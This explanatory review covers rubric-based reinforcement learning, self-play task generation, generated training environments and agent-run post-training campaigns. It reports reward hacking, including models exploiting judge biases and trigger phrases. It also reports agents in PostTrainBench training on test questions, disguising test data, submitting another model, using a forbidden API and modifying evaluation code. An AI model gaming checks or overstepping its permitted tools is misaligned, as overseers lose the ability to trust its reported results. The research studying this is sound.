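Rubrics are more specific than general principles because each one applies to a single question. Goel and colleagues used them to grade research plans. Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner. A rubric might give 5 points for warning about bleeding, 3 for advising the person to ask a doctor or pharmacist, and 2 for suggesting another painkiller. An answer that leaves out only the advice to ask a doctor or pharmacist gets 7 of 10 points, so its reward is 0.7.

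The best judges seem to apply rubrics about as consistently as people do. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, assembled a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Each scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 for agreement with human experts, which is within the range that earlier studies found between human graders. Mahmoud and colleagues then compared cheaper judges with the panel's majority vote. These are the results for medical questions:

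| Judge | Agrees with the panel | Credits a criterion the panel rejects | Rejects a criterion the panel credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |

All four judges were too generous more often than too strict. A common mistake was to give full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, such as naming one of two required side effects.

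### How training amplifies a judge's errors

Suppose a model answers 2% of a set of hard questions correctly, and a judge accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge accepts all 20 correct ones and 49 of the 980 wrong ones. About 71% of the rewarded answers are therefore wrong, even though the judge is right about 95% of the time.

How a judge's errors affect training depends on whether the model can learn which wrong answers the judge accepts. Suppose each round of training doubles the frequency of accepted answers relative to rejected ones. The judge's errors might be random, so that any wrong answer has a 5% chance of being accepted. Or they might be learnable, as when the judge accepts every wrong answer that ends with "I have checked this result", a phrase that initially appears in 5% of wrong answers.

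| | Start | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors: correct answers | 2% | 34% | 93% |
| Learnable errors: correct answers | 2% | 20% | 29% |
| Learnable errors: answers the judge accepts | 7% | 70% | 99% |
| Learnable errors: share of wrong answers the judge accepts | 5% | 63% | 98% |

With random errors, the model still improves because a correct answer is far more likely to earn a reward than a wrong one. Gupta and Joshi measure this advantage as 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate, which is 0.95 here. In theory, learning slows as this number falls and stops when it reaches zero. In one study they cite, a model scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, and 75.9% when all rewards were correct. A different model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, so relying on this tolerance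 is risky.

With learnable errors, the phrase spreads along with the correct answers. Eventually the judge accepts nearly every answer, so all the answers in a group get the same reward and GRPO has nothing left to learn from. Real training could go worse than this example, because the phrase works on every question, while a correct answer works on only one.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced both outcomes with arithmetic problems by altering a correct checker so that it also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model started its answers with it and still did most of the arithmetic correctly. Its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the word was "python", the model wrote Python code and made up the output. Its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the correct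 checker.

Models also find weaknesses that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of the outputs became just "Thought Process:", because the judge tended to accept answers that opened like reasoning. In another study, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. A model that can edit its scoring program may do that instead of doing the task, and so may an agent that runs the training.

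### How reward hacking shows in the training record

The usual sign of reward hacking is that the reward keeps rising while the score on a held-out test levels off or falls. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token, grade the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. Both judges' scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%.

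Generosity alone would make a judge overrate the model by a similar amount throughout training. It would not explain why the other judge's score started to fall. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's own errors might have changed as the answers changed, but the answers had also become more repetitive and template-like.

Mahmoud and colleagues saw the same pattern and measured how the errors grew. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A judge's error rate before training can therefore be a poor guide to its error rate later.

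Reward hacking can also start late in training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge and recorded when the model began to exploit them. In one set of runs, the model began to exploit the judge's preference for certain words at step 116 and its preference for self-praise at step 478. The model tended to find a bias sooner when the favoured feature already appeared in good answers.

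The held-out test must not share the judge's weaknesses, or it can miss damage done by training. After training, the self-praising model's score on an instruction-following benchmark fell from 31.7 to 23.7, but its score on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, rose slightly, from 10.3 to 10.5.

A model can make real gains on a held-out test even when the reward was unsound. Clay and colleagues explain that random rewards can improve mathematics scores if the training questions are all mathematics and the model already tends to answer them correctly. A control run with random rewards would show how much of a gain comes from this effect.

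### Remedies that researchers have tested

The most direct remedy is a better judge. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end. Adding more judges may help less than expected, because they make similar mistakes. One study cited by Gupta and Joshi found that nine frontier judges counted for only about two independent votes.

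A team that can't afford a better judge can try to stop training before the answers get worse. Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to estimate when to stop that doesn't need a judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in the prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became when the rubric was removed. This gap shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The reward from the weaker judge kept rising almost to the end, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop.

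Yang and colleagues tried to make the rubric harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of its criteria at each step. The remaining criteria are the same for every answer to a question, so the comparison stays fair. With about half the criteria removed, Claude's average score late in training was 30.1% on medical questions, compared with 28.2% under ordinary training, and 57.4% on science questions, compared with 50.4%. But stopping ordinary training at its peak would have worked better, with scores of 31.2% and 67.5%, so this method is probably most useful when a team doesn't have enough independent grading to find that peak.

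Researchers have also tried to correct the update for the judge's errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) treats these errors as noise with estimated false-positive and false-negative rates, and reports results close to training without errors. This makes sense for random errors, but when the model can learn to trigger the errors, their rates can change quickly, as they did in the example with the closing phrase. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead simulates attempts to exploit a rubric and repairs the weaknesses before training starts.

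### Deciding what counts as good

A better judge cannot fix a rubric that rewards the wrong things. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with GPT-OSS-120B on medical questions, then had a panel compare its answers with the untrained model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

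The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should include, and less than 9% to checking facts or avoiding unwanted content. A model can write more criteria, but a person still has to decide how much a false claim should count against an otherwise complete answer.

People make the same kind of decision when they write the principles for *Constitutional AI* or a fitness function for Eureka. They can also make it by looking at the results. In one experiment, Ma and colleagues replaced Eureka's training statistics with a person's comments on how a simulated humanoid was running. The new controller was slightly slower, so a fitness function that measured only speed would have ranked it lower, but a large majority of 20 people who compared videos preferred it to the one from Eureka's best automatic reward.

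## Making the tasks and environments a model trains on

Even with a perfect reward, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a task when every attempt earns the same score. It needs tasks that it solves only some of the time. As the model improves, it starts to solve those tasks every time, so a long training run needs a steady supply of new ones. To automate that supply, some researchers have a model set problems for itself, and others have language models build whole environments. An environment consists of a task, the setting in which the model attempts it and the program that scores the attempt.

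### How quickly a task stops being useful

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task, and each attempt passes or fails. If p is the chance that an attempt passes, the chance that all eight get the same score is:

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

| Model's success rate on the task | Chance that all eight attempts score the same |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 20% or 80% | 17% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% |
| 5% or 95% | 66% |
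| 1% or 99% | 92% |

In a batch of 128 tasks, about 127 would give the model something to learn from at a 50% success rate, but only about 43 would at 95%, with the same number of attempts. The useful range is fairly wide, so the success rate doesn't have to be exactly 50%. More attempts per task also help. With 64 attempts at a 95% success rate, the chance that they all get the same score falls to about 4%, but each task then needs eight times as many attempts.

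The success rate has to be measured for each task, because an average can be misleading. A model that always solves half its tasks and never solves the other half averages 50% and learns nothing from any of them.

### A model that sets its own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single model both to invent coding tasks and to solve them. Each task involves a program, an input and the output that the program returns. Hiding one of these gives three kinds of task:

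- The solver predicts the output from the program and the input.
- The solver finds an input that makes the program return a given output.
- The solver writes a program from examples of inputs and outputs. It sees half the examples, and its program must also work on the other half.

For the first two kinds, the model proposes only the program and the input. Python runs the program to get the output, so the answer key doesn't depend on the model's reasoning. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or return different outputs on two runs. The model then attempts the task several times, and its success rate determines what it earns for having proposed it:

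proposer's reward = 0 if the success rate is 0 or 1, and otherwise 1 − success rate

As a solver, the model earns 1 point for a correct answer, loses half a point for a wrong answer in the right format, and loses a whole point for a badly formatted answer. The formula gives the proposer the highest reward for the hardest tasks that the model solves at least once, although Zhao and colleagues say that tasks of moderate difficulty earn the most. A task solved once in eight attempts earns the proposer 0.875, and a task solved four times earns 0.5.

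Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used two copies of a model and no program to check the answers. One copy, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and the other, the Solver, answers each question ten times. The most common answer becomes the answer key. The Challenger's reward depends on what share of the ten answers match it:

Challenger's reward = 1 − 2 × |share that match − ½| − repetition penalty

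The reward cannot fall below zero. The penalty is the share of the batch taken up by similarly worded questions, so a question in a cluster of 16 out of 128 loses 0.125. Leaving the penalty aside, the two formulas compare like this:

| Correct or matching answers out of ten | Reward in Absolute Zero | Reward in R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
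| 9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues chose a peak at a 50% success rate because the variance of a pass-or-fail reward, p × (1 − p) for a success rate p, is highest there. It is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.05 at 95%. In the theory they draw on, this variance sets a lower bound on how much the solver still has to learn from a task.

In each round, the Challenger trains first and then writes 8,000 questions. The Solver trains only on those where between three and seven of its ten answers match. This filter removes questions that are too easy and some that are too vague to have an answer, since the Solver's answers to vague questions tend to differ widely. When Huang and colleagues removed the filter, the average score on general reasoning benchmarks dropped from 31.2 to 26.7.

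Both methods improved their models. Absolute Zero raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding benchmarks and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics, although it trained only on code. Its overall average was 1.8 points above the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 human-curated examples. The mathematics gain is less impressive when compared with Qwen's own instruction-tuned model of the same size, which scored 37.0. Three rounds of R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B from 42.6 to 49.1 on mathematics. A Solver trained on questions from an untrained Challenger reached only 45.0, so most of the gain depended on training the Challenger.

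Both teams say their methods use no data, which is true only of this stage of training. The base models had already learned from vast amounts of human-written text, and people chose the kinds of task, the prompts and the rewards.

### Whether the gains last

R-Zero's gains did not last. Huang and colleagues found that a 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after one round and that the 4-billion-parameter model fell sharply after three, which is only 45 training steps for the Solver. Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for longer in *R-Diverse* and found that the larger model's mathematics score dropped from 49.1 after round three to 42.9 after round five, close to its starting score.

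The obvious suspect is the answer key. As the questions got harder, the most common answer was wrong more often. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, the key's accuracy fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. But Huang and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause, because the smallest model began to decline when about 71% of its answer key was still correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until the figure was below 50%. (These last figures come from a separate check by Gemini, which was harsher than GPT-4o.)

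Li and colleagues blame repetition. They had GPT-4o judge whether each new question was equivalent to one from an earlier round, and the share of repeats rose from 71% to 84%. R-Zero's penalty didn't catch these repeats because it compares wording, and only within one batch. For example, a question about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits can pose the same problem as one about cars and wheels but share few words with it. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) also reports that R-Zero's questions stop developing early in training and that standard measures of wording don't reveal this.

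As a remedy, Li and colleagues have a model translate each question into a short Python solution with the names removed, then compare the solutions with those from every earlier round. With a penalty based on this comparison and some replay of old questions, the score had reached 52.6 after five rounds and was still rising. However, five rounds is not a long run, and GPT-4o still counted 53% of the questions as repeats.

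In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) went much further, running 200 rounds of theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a program can check every proof. The goal was to solve as many of a fixed set of 3,323 problems as possible. For each unsolved problem, a proposer wrote an easier related one as a stepping stone. When the proposer's reward depended only on how often the solver succeeded, it learned to write needlessly convoluted problems. Over 80% of its problems ended up with conclusions of the form "this or that or that". Such problems are hard enough to earn a reward but teach the solver little.

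Bailey and colleagues therefore multiplied the reward by a score from a third copy of the model, which judged whether each problem was clearly stated and relevant to its target. With this addition, a 7-billion-parameter model eventually solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter one, but by then it had made about 1,600 attempts at each problem, while the larger model had only four. A fairer comparison is with ordinary reinforcement learning. Curves fitted to the results predict that the new method would eventually solve 7% more of the problems. The researchers also had to read problems from a long trial run, note what was wrong with them and rewrite the judge's instructions accordingly.

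A team that can work on only one part of such a system should probably start with the filter on new tasks. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) reports that a strict filter kept training stable with every reward tested, and that no reward kept it stable without the filter. When the solver was rewarded for agreeing with itself, giving the proposer access to correct answers made training collapse faster, because a clean set of tasks made it easier for the solver to settle on consistent wrong answers. Training can also be stable without making progress. In Bailey and colleagues' runs, Lean rejected every invalid proof, but the proposer still drifted towards useless problems.

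### Building a whole environment

A mathematics question needs only an answer key. An agent that learns to use a computer needs files, programs or websites to work on, and someone has to build them. Here is what a very simple environment might contain:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | "Count the lines in app.log that contain ERROR and write the number to answer.txt." |
| Starting state | An isolated computer with a log file in which 37 lines contain ERROR |
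| Checking program | Passes if answer.txt contains 37 |
| Reference solution | A command that counts the lines and saves the number |

A language model can write all four parts cheaply. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) reports that generating 1,040 environments cost $80 in model fees, or about 8 cents each. The difficulty is making the four parts consistent with each other. If the model creates a log with 36 matching lines but writes 37 into the checker as the expected answer, training will penalize correct answers.

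Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Endless Terminals*, built 3,255 tasks of this kind without human annotation:

1. A model writes a task, along with hidden notes that give the exact file contents and expected results. Each request draws a topic, a difficulty level and a scenario at random.
2. The model writes the starting state and tests for it. If the tests fail, it gets up to three rounds to fix the problem.
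3. It writes the checking program, and the system confirms that the check fails before anyone has done the task.
4. OpenAI's o3 attempts the task 16 times. The system keeps the task if at least one attempt passes.

The last step removed about half of all candidates. Checking them took far more work than you would expect from the 8-cent figure, since 16 attempts at each of around 6,500 candidates comes to about 100,000 agent sessions.

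Gandhi and colleagues then trained three small models on the tasks with PPO. They tested the models on new tasks from the same generator and on TerminalBench 2.0, a human-written benchmark.

| Model | New tasks from the generator | TerminalBench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0% → 18.2% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7% → 53.3% | 2.2% → 3.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, already fine-tuned on terminal tasks | 42.6% → 59.0% | 1.1% → 6.7% |

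Gandhi and colleagues call the improvements on TerminalBench substantial, but the benchmark has only 89 tasks, so Qwen2.5-7B's gain is equivalent to about one more solved task and the best model's to about five. The benchmark is very hard for models this small, so a low score was likely even with good training tasks. Still, Qwen2.5-7B's gain on the generator's own tasks was 35 times as large in percentage points, and reporting only those results would give a very different impression of what the model had learned.

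### Tasks that nobody can solve

Generated tasks are often impossible, for example because a log file is missing or a web shop has no button for the purchase that the task requires. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), only 48.6% of the tasks in newly generated web environments could be completed. Three rounds of automatic repair raised this to 90.7%, and further rounds helped little. When so many tasks are broken, repairing them seems better than deleting them, because it keeps the kinds of task that the generator often gets wrong.

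Agents also learned better in the repaired environments. They learned poorly in the raw ones because the environments themselves caused many of the failures. Rewards for partial progress gave only limited help there, because a broken environment can also record progress incorrectly. These comparisons used generated test environments, so they are weaker evidence about agents on real websites.

Testing tasks with a strong model, as Gandhi and colleagues did, cannot distinguish an impossible task from a very hard one. Their method discards every task that o3 cannot solve. This doesn't matter much when the model in training is far weaker, but a laboratory training its best model has nothing stronger to test with. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) instead verifies that the environment for each of its 555 machine-learning research tasks works, without requiring a model to succeed. In up to 256 attempts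 per task, GPT-5 beat the baseline at least once on 360 tasks and never produced a valid solution on 72. Those 72 may include the most valuable tasks in the set, as well as broken tasks that verification missed.

Another option is to begin with the solution, as *AutoGym* (2026) does, whereas a model usually writes a task before anyone knows whether the environment contains a way to complete it. *Absolute Zero* does something similar on a small scale, because the program and its input exist before the question. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), a model writes a program that carries out the task on a copy of a website. If the program works, its result becomes the answer key.

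### Checkers that accept wrong solutions

Filtering by success can let exploitable tasks through. Suppose the checker in the log example tests only whether answer.txt exists. An agent can then pass by creating an empty file, so o3 will almost certainly pass at least once, and the filter will keep the task. A model that trains on it may learn to create empty files instead of doing the task, which is worse than the computing time that an impossible task mostly wastes.

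*UI-Mate* (2026), which describes a system for training agents to use graphical interfaces, sets out two conditions that every checker must meet:

check(starting state) = 0 and check(reference end state) = 1

The bad checker passes both tests because answer.txt doesn't exist at the start and does exist at the end. *UI-Mate* therefore adds a separate stage that stress-tests and repairs each checker. For the log task, useful tests would include an empty file, the number 36, and a correct number saved under the wrong name. The checker should reject all three but accept 37 followed by a blank line.

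Someone setting up such a pipeline can also look for loopholes by instructing an agent to pass the checks without doing the tasks, and then reading the attempts that succeed. The agent should be a different model from the one that wrote the checkers, because that model may overlook the same loopholes again.

### Thousands of tasks that teach the same thing

Environments can be solvable and correctly scored but still cover too narrow a range of tasks. Gandhi and colleagues drew topics at random to get variety, yet file operations and log management were the largest categories. Their best model solved none of the 11 TerminalBench tasks in mathematics, machine learning and model training. It also repeated the same commands in 39% of its failures, so narrow training tasks only partly explain the failures.

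The number of environments is therefore a poor measure of how much a model can learn from them. Comparing solutions, as Li and colleagues do, is a better test than comparing wording, at least for tasks with short solutions. Testing the model on a benchmark from another source is better still. If scores keep rising on the generator's tasks but not on the benchmark, the model needs different kinds of tasks more than additional tasks of the same kind.

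### NVIDIA's star-counting environment

NVIDIA's July 2026 tutorial, *How to Run an Autoresearch Workflow with RL Agent Skills*, gives an unusually clear example of an agent building an environment, though it also promotes the company's training software and rented GPUs. The tutorial uses OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with GPT-5.5 and a single GPU.

A person asked Codex to write an environment called "star count", using an existing one about clicking circles as a model. Codex wrote a program that draws coloured stars on canvases of different sizes and asks how many there are of each colour. The program places the stars itself, so the correct counts are available for every image without anyone labelling it. The person then gave Codex five hours to train Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a small model that can read images. Codex measured accuracy on 64 images that it had kept out of training:

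| Training | Accuracy | Images fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 16 of 64 |
| First short run | 78.1% | 50 of 64 |
| 2,048 examples | 95.3% | 61 of 64 |
| 4,096 examples | 96.9% | 62 of 64 |

The demonstration shows that an agent can turn a one-sentence request into a working generator, with answers reliable enough to train on. The agent had help from a similar environment and from written instructions for the software. The demonstration is weaker evidence about the trained model, because the test images came from the same generator as the training images. It is unclear whether the model would count stars in a photograph better than before. With 64 images, 62 correct answers are compatible with a true accuracy from about 89% to 99%, and the last two runs differ by a single image. The figures come from Codex's own summary, and Owen and Bye's experience with agents' write-ups is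 a good reason to rerun the test independently.

The improvement came from supervised fine-tuning, although the tutorial is about tools for reinforcement learning. Codex used fine-tuning because GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, had failed to improve accuracy on the task in an earlier session. NVIDIA doesn't explain why GRPO failed. The 25% starting accuracy doesn't show whether the tasks were at a suitable difficulty, because the model may have got the same easy images right every time and the same crowded ones wrong. Fine-tuning avoids that problem because the model learns directly from the correct counts instead of having to find them by trial and error. When a generator can supply the right answer to every task, fine-tuning is worth trying first.

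## Running a whole post-training campaign

In NVIDIA's star-counting demonstration, a person chose the task, the method of generating data and the model. In a post-training campaign, the agent decides much more. It gets a base model, some GPUs and a score to raise, and it has to find data, pick training methods and decide which of the models it trained to submit.

### Ten hours, one GPU and one benchmark

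*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one H100 GPU to raise a small base model's score on a single benchmark. The study used four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven benchmarks covering mathematics, science, coding, function calling, creative writing and health advice. The agents could search the web and use any training method, but they got no starter code or data. The rules forbade training on test questions, changing the evaluation and submitting a different model.

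When the results came out in March 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. The untrained models averaged 7.5%, and the official instruction-tuned versions averaged 51.1%. (The average gives more weight to benchmarks on which official post-training had helped least.)

Much of the agents' gain probably came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B scored 8.5% on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions on which guessing would score 25%. With a few worked examples in the prompt and no training, the base models averaged 18.1%, about five points below the best agent.

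In three cases an agent's model beat the official one:

| Base model | Benchmark | Agent's version | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | BFCL (function calling) | 89% | 67% |
| SmolLM3-3B | BFCL | 91% | 84% |
| Gemma-3-4B | GPQA | 33% | 31% |

These wins are less surprising than they look, because the official models also have to chat, write code and behave safely, while an agent could train for a single benchmark at the expense of everything else. GPQA has 448 questions, so the two-point lead on it is about nine questions and could easily be luck.

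Scores have risen since March. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) lists public PostTrainBench results of 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 32.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 32.0% for Kimi K3, but none for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol's models beat the official ones on function calling (94.4% against 85.0%) but are still far behind in creative writing (26.4% against 70.2%) and competition mathematics (7.5% against 29.2%).

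### How the agents cheated

Rank and colleagues had a model judge audit each run's code and data, and gave any run that broke the rules the base model's score. In one extended round of testing, the judge flagged 23 violations by five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, the top scorer, had 12 flags in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had none. The agents broke the rules in several ways:

- *Training on the test.* MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times.
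- *Disguising test questions.* Claude Opus 4.6 put coding problems from the test into its "synthetic" data and added a suffix to the function names.
- *Working backwards from failures.* Claude Opus 4.6 looked up which function-calling questions its model had failed, by number, and wrote training examples to match.
- *Submitting another model.* Kimi K2.5 gave up on fine-tuning and handed in the official instruction-tuned version.
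- *Using a forbidden tool.* About two and a half hours into a run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it could not use OpenAI's API to generate training data. At about hour seven, after several failed attempts at training, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule had dropped out of its context.

Some violations look more like carelessness. BFCL's test questions are on Hugging Face in a subset labelled "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained on them in runs with three of the four base models. The same agent produced the 89% BFCL result, and although that run must have passed the judge, the judge can miss violations.

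Newer models have not solved the problem. In *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 before choosing the older Opus 4.6 for their experiments. The newer models either gave very uneven results or contaminated their training data, and some of Fable 5's runs modified the official evaluation code.

### Four agents, 32 GPUs and 104 hours

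In October 2026, Zhou, Wang and colleagues at ByteDance and three American universities reported a much larger campaign in *Athanor*. They gave four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 eight GPUs each and asked them to post-train Qwen3-4B-Base. A single model had to improve in mathematics, logic, code, general knowledge, instruction following and multi-step action, which meant doing household tasks in a text game called ALFWorld.

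The agents made all the research decisions, but people had carefully prepared the environment. It included 447 public datasets, filtered to remove text that overlapped with the tests. Starter code covered fine-tuning, GRPO, merging models and replaying expert games of ALFWorld. An agent could start a training job or an evaluation with one command and received the result in its session when the job finished. Without any changes, the starter code raised the base model's score from 16.1 to 36.4.

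The agents could not call or download any other model as a teacher. They could see every scored answer on a development suite of six tests. A second suite, which the agents did not know about, tested the same six skills with different questions.

After the campaign, Zhou and colleagues retested the main models with a higher limit on answer length. The original settings, fixed before the campaign began, had cut off long answers and badly lowered the scores of Qwen's own reasoning models.

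| Model | Development, original settings | Hidden, original settings | Development, later settings | Hidden, later settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 16.1 | 8.7 | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| Starter code, unchanged | 36.4 | 20.4 | Not tested | Not tested |
| The agents' model | 66.1 | 46.7 | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 66.4 | 48.0 | 66.5 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 56.8 | 41.0 | 80.5 | 63.0 |

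The agents' model scores slightly higher than Qwen's instruct model under the later settings, which the paper uses for its headline figures, and slightly lower under the original settings. All four differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the two models are best described as tied.

The campaign cost about $11,800, of which $10,800 was GPU time at rental prices and $1,074 was the agents' inference. The agents spent 87% of the time waiting for jobs and less than 4% reasoning. Their best score reached 50 after $1,100 and 60 after $2,400, and the last six points cost about $8,000.

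### The recipe, stage by stage

The winning model went through four stages:

| Stage | What the agents did | Best score along the way |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Trained on public examples, mostly long reasoning traces | 49.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | Used GRPO, with some attempts decoded greedily | 61.7 |
| Merging | Averaged several agents' models and exaggerated the result | 65.5 |
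| Self-distillation | Trained on the model's own shortest correct answers, then averaged again | 66.1 |

For fine-tuning, each agent built its own mixture of roughly 300,000 to 600,000 examples. Within an hour, all four had picked the same main source, AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, a public collection of reasoning traces. It supplied 76% to 87% of the public data in each mixture. None of the agents ran a controlled comparison with another source.

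The most inventive step came at the start of reinforcement learning. Five of the development suite's six tests used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Agent 3 read through its fine-tuned model's unfinished answers and found that many had got stuck repeating themselves, including 331 of 351 in coding and 238 of 292 in logic. It started GRPO, but after 25 steps the model looped as often as before. GRPO was training on randomly sampled answers, which rarely loop, so there were very few loops to penalise.

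Agent 3 then rewrote the rollout code so that each attempt had a one-in-four chance of using greedy decoding. Suppose a group of eight attempts contains two greedy ones that loop and six sampled ones, three of which are correct. The mean reward is 0.375, which gives the correct answers an advantage of +1.29 and the loops −0.77, so training now makes loops less likely.

After 20 steps, loops among the validation answers had dropped from 86 to 18. After 40 steps, the development score had risen from 49.7 to 57.3, though Agent 3 had also rebuilt its training problems, which may account for part of the gain. All four agents were using the new rollout code within six hours of its first use. The finished model did just as well when the later settings sampled every answer, so the fix does not seem limited to greedy evaluation.

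Merging takes no training at all. In the simplest version, each weight of the new model is the average of the corresponding weights in two existing models. Agent 4 combined three agents' RL models, which had scored 59.6, 59.6 and 61.7, into one that scored 63.3. Agent 3 then moved this model further away from the base model:

new weight = base weight + f × (merged weight − base weight)

If a weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.60 in the merged one, setting f to 1.2 makes it 0.62. The first evaluation at this setting gave 64.6, but the average of four evaluations was 64.0. Agent 4 used the same method on later models, with f at 1.3, and reached 65.5. Raising f improved some skills and weakened others. The logic score rose from 56.4 to 63.0 when f went from 1.0 to 1.2, and the knowledge score fell from 66.8 to 63.8 when f went from 1.1 to 1.3.

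These merges depended on the agents sharing their models. At first, for nearly 16 hours, they read each other's files but never fetched a teammate's model. The operator, who ran the campaign but gave no research advice, then told them that only the team's best submission would count. This had always been the rule, but the agents' instructions had left it out. The first transfer came 56 seconds after the operator's message. From hour 21 on, every new best model combined the work of several agents.

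In the last stage, self-distillation, the agents sampled four answers to each training problem from a merged model, kept the shortest correct one and fine-tuned on those answers. Agent 3's first round used 4,840 answers and raised the score by one point. Later rounds added almost nothing. Agent 3 preferred short answers because the model often hit the length limit on logic puzzles, but this did not fix the problem. About 17% of logic answers hit the limit before self-distillation, and 17.5% did in the final model. The model rarely solved the largest puzzles, and almost never with a short answer, so it had few short solutions to learn from.

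The training steps that Zhou and colleagues list for the winning model add up to about 640 GPU-hours, compared with 3,086 for all the campaign's jobs. The list leaves out at least one fine-tuning run. Someone who already knew the recipe could probably repeat it in about a fifth of the GPU time, since much of the rest went to evaluations and to models that the agents abandoned.

### What the tie with Qwen's model is worth

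The averages hide large differences between skills. These are the hidden-test scores under the later settings:

| Skill | The agents' model | Qwen instruct | Qwen reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 33.3 | 42.5 | 60.5 |
| Logic | 62.5 | 77.7 | 92.0 |
| Code | 37.9 | 33.6 | 55.1 |
| Knowledge | 43.3 | 36.5 | 49.6 |
| Instruction following | 37.6 | 30.3 | 46.5 |
| Multi-step action | 74.7 | 66.8 | 74.1 |

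If multi-step action were left out of the average, the agents' model would trail the instruct model by 1.2 points here and by 4.2 points under the original settings. The agents had trained their model directly on expert games of ALFWorld, and the hidden test used two other kinds of task from the same game. Qwen's developers probably did not prepare as specifically for ALFWorld.

The comparison with the instruct model also favors the agents' model, because the agents' model writes out its reasoning before it answers and the instruct model does not. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which also reasons before answering, scores almost 15 points higher than the agents' model on the hidden test.

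The ban on teacher models was also looser than it sounds. The agents could not query a stronger model for answers, but most of their data consisted of reasoning traces that a stronger model had generated. This isn't an unfair advantage, because Qwen's developers also trained their small models on the output of larger ones. But it means the campaign tested what agents can build from public resources, which include a lot of other people's post-training work.

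Agents were better at spotting badly formatted data than wrong data. They dropped 1,093 examples that the reward program could not score and repaired a step that had marked every logic puzzle as a duplicate. One agent noticed that some reference answers looked like noise and planned a filter to remove them, but never ran it.

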